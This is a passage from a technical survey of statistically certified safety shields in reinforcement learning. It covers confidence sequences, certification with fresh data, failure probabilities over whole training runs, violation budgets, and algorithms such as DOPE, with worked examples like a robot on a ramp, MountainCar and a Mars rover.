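The transitions in a certification rollout are not independent, because each step starts where the last one ended. Earlier outcomes therefore affect which features appear in the regression. Hashimoto and colleagues handle this with a self-normalized bound, of the kind that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) proved in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. It is a mixture of martingales, like the normal mixture for a single state-action pair. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) notes that it holds at all times simultaneously, however the inputs depend on the past. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it gives

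β = √d + ½ √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det V ),

where V is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all observed feature vectors φ.

A horizon of more than one step creates another dependence. The calculation works backwards, so the result for each step becomes the regression target for the step before it. If both regressions use the same data, the target depends on the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require an independent certification dataset for each step, or 100 datasets for a horizon of 100 steps, and divide δ among the steps.

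*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) avoids this by proving a bound for every target that its algorithm could produce. The margin then grows roughly in proportion to d instead of √d. Splitting the same total amount of data over h steps widens the margin by a factor of about √h, so, ignoring constants, splitting gives a narrower margin when h is smaller than d.

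Hashimoto and colleagues also require a certification policy that does not depend on the learner or the current shield. This keeps the proof simple, but the rollouts cannot use any shield the system has learned so far. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could fall during certification.

The requirement is stricter than necessary. The proof in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires only that the candidate be fixed, given the history, before the fresh samples arrive. By the tape argument, each certification outcome is then still a fresh draw, even if the robot acts under the current shield. In a finite MDP, however, rollouts under that shield would yield no data on the actions it still blocks.

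### Retrying after a failure

The guarantee covers one update. Hashimoto and colleagues call for a new certification batch for each update, but they allow each test an error probability of δ and leave control of the total error probability over repeated updates to future work. For such a scheme, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) calculate in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* that if every proposal is bad and each passes independently with probability δ, the chance that at least one of M proposals passes is 1 − (1 − δ)ᴹ. With δ = 0.05, this chance exceeds one half after 14 tests.

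After a failed test, the agent keeps learning under the old shield, and the algorithm may propose the same set again at the next update. If a bad set has a 5% chance of passing each test, it will take 20 attempts on average to pass, even though every test uses fresh data. Each retry therefore needs its own share of δ. Sun and colleagues use confidence spending with the quadratic rule, and they count rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* likewise forbids resetting the count after a rejection. According to *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, the usual practice is to repeat the test at the same error level, which gives no overall guarantee.

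Reusing the certification data for a retry is riskier if the new proposal depends on the test results. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, a system answers every stored test case correctly and everything else incorrectly, so it always passes.

Test data can validly be reused if it does not influence which policies are proposed. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train new policies in a simulator and test them on recordings of a safe policy in the real environment. If a policy fails the test, they test the next one on the same recordings and add more if necessary. Their proof requires that the recordings and test results have no influence on the new policies, and that the designers fix the error shares before collecting the recordings.

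The same argument probably applies to the shield of Hashimoto and colleagues. A failed test leaves the shield and the learning data unchanged, so the next proposal is the same as if no test had taken place. One certification dataset could then be used for every attempt until the first success, as long as each attempt has its own share of δ. After a success, the new shield affects what the agent does, so the next proposal needs a fresh dataset.

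### A car in a valley

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a modified version of MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They removed the usual limits on the car's movement so that it could leave the safe region (positions from −1.5 to 0.6 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07). The model has 108 features, and the algorithm computes the safe set on a grid of 6,000 points. They trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. The table covers the first 4,000 training steps.

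| Learner | Shield | Runs without an unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | yes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | yes | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement in safety is far too large to be chance, although 30 safe runs are still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about one run in nine (the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0 to 0.116). SARSA reached the goal in three fewer runs with the shield. Hashimoto and colleagues think the shield may block some of the fast movements that the car needs, but the difference could also be chance.

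These results do not test the statistical guarantee. The simulated car moves without randomness, so as its starting position changes, the probability of landing in a given set jumps between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of smooth features cannot jump, so the simulation is not a linear MDP. Hashimoto and colleagues also tuned the confidence term by hand instead of calculating it from δ. They do not report how much certification data they used or how many proposals failed.

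They may have tuned β because its formula would require so much data. In a finite MDP with 108 state-action pairs, all visited equally often, and δ = 0.05, reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 335,000 visits to each pair, or 36 million transitions in total. If the designers fixed the number of visits in advance and divided δ among the pairs, Hoeffding's inequality would require only about 1,540 visits to each. The regression bound is worth using only when the features let many pairs share their data.

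### The price of using data once

The ramp example shows how much data splitting requires over a whole run. Suppose the robot slips on exactly 10% of its crossings, λ is 0.2, and the designers divide a total δ of 0.05 equally among M updates. Each update tests the ramp on n new crossings with a Hoeffding interval, where n is just large enough for the test to open the ramp. The last column shows the margin the designers would get if they instead applied one normal mixture, tuned to 100 crossings, to all the certification data.

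| Updates, M | Crossings per test, n | Total crossings, Mn | Margin of each test | Margin of the confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

Dividing δ among more tests widens each interval only slightly. The main drawback is that each test uses none of the earlier data. After ten updates the robot has made 3,000 certification crossings, but the latest interval uses only 300 of them. The confidence sequence uses all of them and could have opened the ramp after 240.

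Discarding data also makes a shield more restrictive. Baheri and Wei use only a preset number of outcomes per state-action pair, as R-max does. On a small grid with 12,000 recorded episodes, their shield blocked 50.5% of the pairs. It would have blocked 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

In return, splitting puts no conditions on how the algorithm arrives at a proposal. The proposal could be a shield based on LUI, whose intervals have no guarantee, or the output of a neural network, because the certification test would provide the guarantee. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) describes a similar choice for agents that plan with a learned model. Fresh verification allows any change between rounds but uses up some of the allowed failure probability each time, while a confidence statement that covers all uses at once counts against it only once.

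Fresh data are also useful when the environment changes, because a new certification batch reflects the warehouse floor as it is now. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) start new tests at regular intervals for this reason and give each its own share of δ. Their method bounds how much the risk may have risen since each test, and the controller uses a certificate only while that bound is small enough. Otherwise it looks for another certificate and, if it has none, falls back on a cautious setting that the designers know to be safe.

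## The failure probability of a whole training run

A certification test covers one shield, but a training run may use dozens, so designers will want to know how likely it is that every shield was sound and how many episodes will end in a violation. A shield is sound if every policy it admits keeps the risk over a whole episode at or below λ in the true environment. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is sound whenever its intervals contain the true probabilities.

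### How many shields can go wrong

If an algorithm computes M shields from data and each set of intervals has its own failure probability δ, the union bound guarantees only that all M shields are sound with probability at least 1 − Mδ. If the algorithm instead uses one confidence sequence per transition and divides δ among the transitions once, all the shields are sound with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of how many it computes or when it updates them.

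The table shows both guarantees for K = 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05.

| New shield | Shields based on data, M | Separate δ for each set | Confidence sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 1,000 episodes | 9 | 55% | 95% |
| every 250 episodes | 39 | none | 95% |
| every episode | 9,999 | none | 95% |

"None" means that the union bound guarantees nothing, not that a failure is likely.

### From sound shields to unsafe episodes

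Consider episode k. The history before it starts already determines whether the current shield's intervals contain the true probabilities, although nobody can check. Call this event Gₖ. If it occurred, the chance of a violation given the history is at most λ, whichever admitted policy the agent follows. If it did not, the chance could be as high as 1. Therefore

P(violation in episode k) ≤ λ · P(Gₖ) + P(not Gₖ) ≤ λ + δ.

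Expected values add up even when the episodes depend on one another, so **the expected number of unsafe episodes is at most K(λ + δ)**. The derivation requires a shield that limits the risk of the whole episode and an agent that always obeys it. A shield that checks each action separately does not limit that risk, as the example with four ramps showed.

With K = 10,000 and λ = δ = 0.05, the bound is 1,000 unsafe episodes. Half of the bound comes from λ, which allows about 500 unsafe episodes in a run with sound shields. The other half comes from δ, the 5% chance that the shields are unsound, in which case all 10,000 episodes could be unsafe. Most runs should therefore have about 500 unsafe episodes or fewer, but a few could have thousands.

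Because K is fixed in advance, we can use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to make "near 500" precise. The number of violations under sound shields exceeds Kλ + √(K ln(1/α)/2) with probability at most α. For α = 0.05, this threshold is 622. There is also a 5% chance of unsound shields, so the run has at most 622 unsafe episodes with probability at least 90%.

If the update schedule is fixed, the bound of 1,000 also holds when each set of intervals has its own δ, provided that each set accounts for random visit counts. But the failures can then be spread over more runs. With nine separate sets, up to 45% of runs could contain an unsound shield, compared with 5% for confidence sequences. If the algorithm chooses the update times based on the data, the 5% bound is no longer guaranteed even for a single shield.

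A run with only sound shields can still have many accidents. If every episode has a risk of exactly 0.05, independently of the others, the chance of 10,000 episodes without a violation is about 10⁻²²³. The chance of at least one violation is at most δ + Kλ. To keep this bound at 10% with δ = 0.05 and K = 10,000 episodes, λ must be 0.000005. Confirming that a ramp is this safe with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would take about 738,000 planned crossings without a slip.

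### Why the future must stay out of the condition

Whether the intervals hold forever depends partly on what happens in each episode, so the derivation cannot be shortened by assuming that they do and concluding that each episode then has a risk of at most λ.

Suppose the ramp's true slip probability is 0.10, the Beta confidence sequence uses δ = 0.05, and the robot has made 68 safe crossings in a row. The interval still contains 0.10, but one more safe crossing would push its upper end below 0.10. If we condition on the interval always containing the true probability, the 69th crossing is certain to end in a slip, although its actual risk is 0.10.

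Such histories are rare, and this one has probability 0.0008. Averaged over all histories, the probability of a violation in episode k, given that the intervals hold forever, is at most λ/(1 − δ), or 0.0526 in the example. The error is small on average but can be extreme after a particular history. A correct statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode in the run has a risk of at most λ given what happened before it.

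### Replacing a shield during an episode

So far each shield has stayed in place for a whole episode. Replacing it halfway through causes a problem for shields that track risk.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps a violation budget, the probability of a violation that it still allows for the rest of the episode. The budget starts at λ. At each step, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions and a new budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected new budget is at most the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. Each state's budget must be at least the worst-case remaining risk under the safest behaviour, so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduced the same mechanism for known probabilities under the name "safety level".

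Suppose an episode contains two ramps, each with a detour beside it and a known slip probability of 0.2. With λ = 0.2, the robot may cross the first ramp. The stairwell, where the robot ends up if it slips, gets a budget of 1, which leaves 0 for the far side of the ramp, since 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2. After a safe crossing, the robot therefore has to take the second detour.

Suppose the algorithm replaces the shield between the two ramps, and the new shield starts with a fresh budget of 0.2. The robot is then allowed to cross again, which raises the risk of the episode to 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36. Each shield is sound for an episode that starts when the shield does, but together they allow almost twice the limit.

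Heck and colleagues' algorithm computes the risk a policy has already incurred along a history. At each step, it adds the amount by which the chosen action raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that step. For the two crossings, this also gives 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2. The algorithm uses exact transition probabilities, so passing the budget itself forward is simpler with learned intervals.

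A replacement preserves the bound under two conditions:

- The new shield starts with the budget that the old one had left.
- In the current state, the worst-case risk under the safest behaviour, computed from the new intervals, is at most this budget.

If the new shield fails the second condition, the old one can stay in place until the episode ends. Suppose all the intervals used so far contain the true probabilities. Then the expected next budget is never larger than the current one, and replacing the shield leaves the budget unchanged, so the expected budget stays at or below λ throughout the episode. Since an unsafe state has a budget of 1, the probability of reaching one is at most λ. Allowing for the chance that an interval misses the true probability raises the bound to λ + δ, as before. This bound requires the old and new intervals to be valid simultaneously, which a confidence sequence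 already guarantees.

Other methods divide risk differently. *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step a share of the risk. It proves that the episode is safe enough if the shares total at most the limit and a backup policy is safe enough from the start. A replacement shield could take over the shares of the remaining steps. In *ProSh* (2025), the budget is an expected discounted cost, which the shield preserves only approximately. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the budget is for statistical errors, so it corresponds to δ. Whenever the shield relies on a new estimate, the budget falls by the probability that the estimate is wrong.

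A violation budget can also end the lock-in described earlier, in which the agent collects no data on a blocked ramp. The worst-case risk of an untried ramp is 1, but the shield can let the robot cross with probability 0.2 and take the detour otherwise, since 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2. The robot then explores the ramp in one episode out of five without exceeding λ. With the Beta test and slips on exactly 10% of crossings, the shield opens the ramp fully after about 160 crossings. This takes at most about 800 episodes on average, and the robot falls about 16 times. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their shield only once, so exploring this way would require combining their budget with a confidence sequence.

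### Intervals that only shrink

An algorithm that recomputes its intervals can also intersect each new one with all the earlier ones. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) does this for a robot, such as a Mars rover, that must find valuable places while avoiding steep ground.

The rover knows exactly where each action leads, but it has to estimate each location's safety score g(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. It does this by averaging noisy measurements taken at and near s. The margin of error has a fixed part, which allows for differences between neighbouring locations, and a part that shrinks as measurements accumulate. A supermartingale bound makes the confidence intervals valid at every time step, and a union bound extends this to all locations. The designers must also supply a safe starting area and a constant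 L that limits how quickly the score changes with distance.

After each measurement, the algorithm intersects the new interval for g(s) with the previous ones, so the lower end l(s) can only rise. It admits a new location s if some location s′ that it has already certified satisfies

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

The rover must also be able to reach s from the certified area and return. The lower ends never fall, so certified locations stay certified and the safe set can only grow.

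The safety proof is by induction. The starting area is safe by assumption. If every location certified so far is safe and all the intervals contain the true scores, then g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h. Every step relies on the same event, that all the intervals contain the true scores, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The rover therefore avoids unsafe ground for an unlimited time with at least that probability. The bound has no Kλ term because the rover's movements are deterministic.

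Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain and counted slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe. The algorithm had no violations, while the older method they compared it with had one. They report 1,979 certified safe states, but the grid has 1,600 cells, so the figure cannot be a count of distinct cells.

Intersection means that a shield's worst-case risk for an action can never rise, so an action that meets the limit will continue to meet it. Intersection also ensures that a replacement during an episode always meets the second condition above, as long as the designers keep the lower of the old and new numerical bounds on the risk. The old bound was at most the remaining budget, so the lower of the two is too.

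An intersection of confidence intervals contains the true value only if every interval does, so the intervals must be valid simultaneously. When a shield keeps recomputing a fixed-sample interval such as Clopper–Pearson, later data can correct an upper end that has fallen below the true value, but intersecting the intervals makes that error permanent.

Sometimes the intersection is empty. Suppose the robot makes 100 safe crossings, which gives a Beta interval from 0 to 0.073. Then the floor gets oilier, and the robot slips on 30 of the next 100 crossings. The interval for all 200 crossings starts at 0.078, so no slip probability lies in both. Either at least one interval missed the true slip probability by chance, which has a probability of at most δ, or the slip probability was not constant. Checking for an empty intersection therefore tests the model's assumptions, with a false-alarm probability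 of at most δ over the whole run. If the intersection is empty, a shield should stop relying on the intervals and switch to behaviour that the designers know to be safe. The algorithm of Murali and colleagues includes no step for this case.

### A new policy in every episode

Constrained reinforcement learning, which limits an expected cost instead of blocking actions, has long used a single probabilistic event to cover a whole run. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that recomputes its policy before every episode, and proves that with probability at least 1 − 5δ, all K policies keep the expected cost of an episode within the limit. The 5δ consists of 2δ for the transition probabilities, 2δ for the rewards and costs, and δ for a bound on the visit counts. The confidence margins contain ln(2SAHK/δ), where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions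 and steps per episode, so the designers must fix K, the number of episodes, in advance.

Like UCRL2, DOPE picks a model from its confidence set in which the expected reward is high. The cost in that model may be too low, so DOPE adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each state-action pair. The penalty is the margin for the cost itself plus H times the sum of the margins for the transitions. If the confidence sets are correct, a policy's true expected cost is at most its penalized cost in the chosen model, so any policy whose penalized cost is within the limit also meets the limit in the real environment.

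If the cost is 1 for falling into the stairwell and 0 otherwise, the limit on the expected cost is a limit on the risk of falling, and the derivation above gives at most K(λ + 5δ) unsafe episodes on average. When costs accumulate within an episode, the guarantee is less informative, because an expected cost of 5 could mean that half the episodes cost 10 and the rest cost nothing. Bura and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not guarantee a limit on the cost of individual episodes.

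At the start of training, the penalties may be so large that no policy qualifies. DOPE therefore begins by following a baseline policy that the designers know to be safe. The number of episodes it does this for grows like S²AH⁴ divided by the square of the gap between the limit and the baseline's cost. For the ramp, with three states, two actions, two steps, a limit of 0.2 and the detour as the baseline, this is 7,200 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

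After that, DOPE can explore by choosing actions at random, as the budget shield does, but much more slowly. With K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for an untried ramp is about 436, because the formula does not cap it at the worst possible cost of 1. The policy may therefore cross at most about once in 2,200 episodes, compared with once in five for the budget shield.

In simulations with 20 runs per environment, DOPE never exceeded the limit on the expected cost, while an earlier algorithm without the penalty did. In the two main environments, the cost measures only how often the agent picks a certain action, so random accidents never add to it.

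*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) identifies a small gap in the proof. Bura and colleagues assume that the penalty never rises, but their margin depends on the observed variance as well as the visit count. On the ramp, the margin for the slip probability is 0.72 after 100 safe crossings and rises to 0.79 if the next crossing ends in a slip. A policy that met the limit before may then fail it. Yu and colleagues replace the sum of the margins with an upper bound that depends only on the visit count and so never increases. The gap concerns whether any policy meets the penalized limit, so an algorithm that returns to the baseline whenever none does would remain safe even with the original margins.

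### What no interval can repair

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the model describes the environment correctly. A confidence sequence remains valid under any policy and any schedule of updates, but not if the slip probability changes. Suppose the robot has slipped on 100 of 1,000 crossings when the slip probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If 30% of the later crossings end in a slip, the upper end of the Beta interval stays below 0.2 for about 460 more crossings, so the robot slips about 138 more times before the shield closes the ramp. With intersected intervals, the upper end cannot rise, so the ramp stays open until the intersection becomes empty, after about 560 more crossings.

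A separate monitor can react faster if it discards old data. The monitor of Cao and colleagues restarts in every episode and limits the probability of a false alarm to α per episode. With α = 0.05, it could raise up to 500 false alarms on average over 10,000 episodes.

The state description can also omit something that affects the risk. Suppose the ramp is oily on half of all days, at random, and the robot slips with probability 0.25 on those days and 0.05 on the others. If the model has no state for oil, the estimate converges to 0.15, and a shield with λ = 0.2 keeps the ramp open every day. More data narrow the interval around 0.15, which is not the slip probability on any day.

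A transition missing from the assumed graph has no confidence interval. If the detour leads to the stairwell once in 100 trips and the graph omits this transition, the shield assigns the detour a risk of 0. A robot that takes the detour in all 10,000 episodes falls about 100 times. The first fall shows that the graph is wrong, so the designers should treat any unexpected transition as a reason to stop training. If they don't know the graph, they need an assumption such as a minimum transition probability, for the reason Kueffner and colleagues give.

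Finally, intervals cannot make up for deliberately taking actions that exceed the risk limit. If the probability that an episode includes such an action is at most ρ, the bound on the episode's risk becomes λ + δ + ρ. In the system of Brorholt and colleagues, nearly every 100-step episode contains a random choice from all actions, so ρ may be close to 1 and the bound almost useless. Their fallback also adds to ρ.
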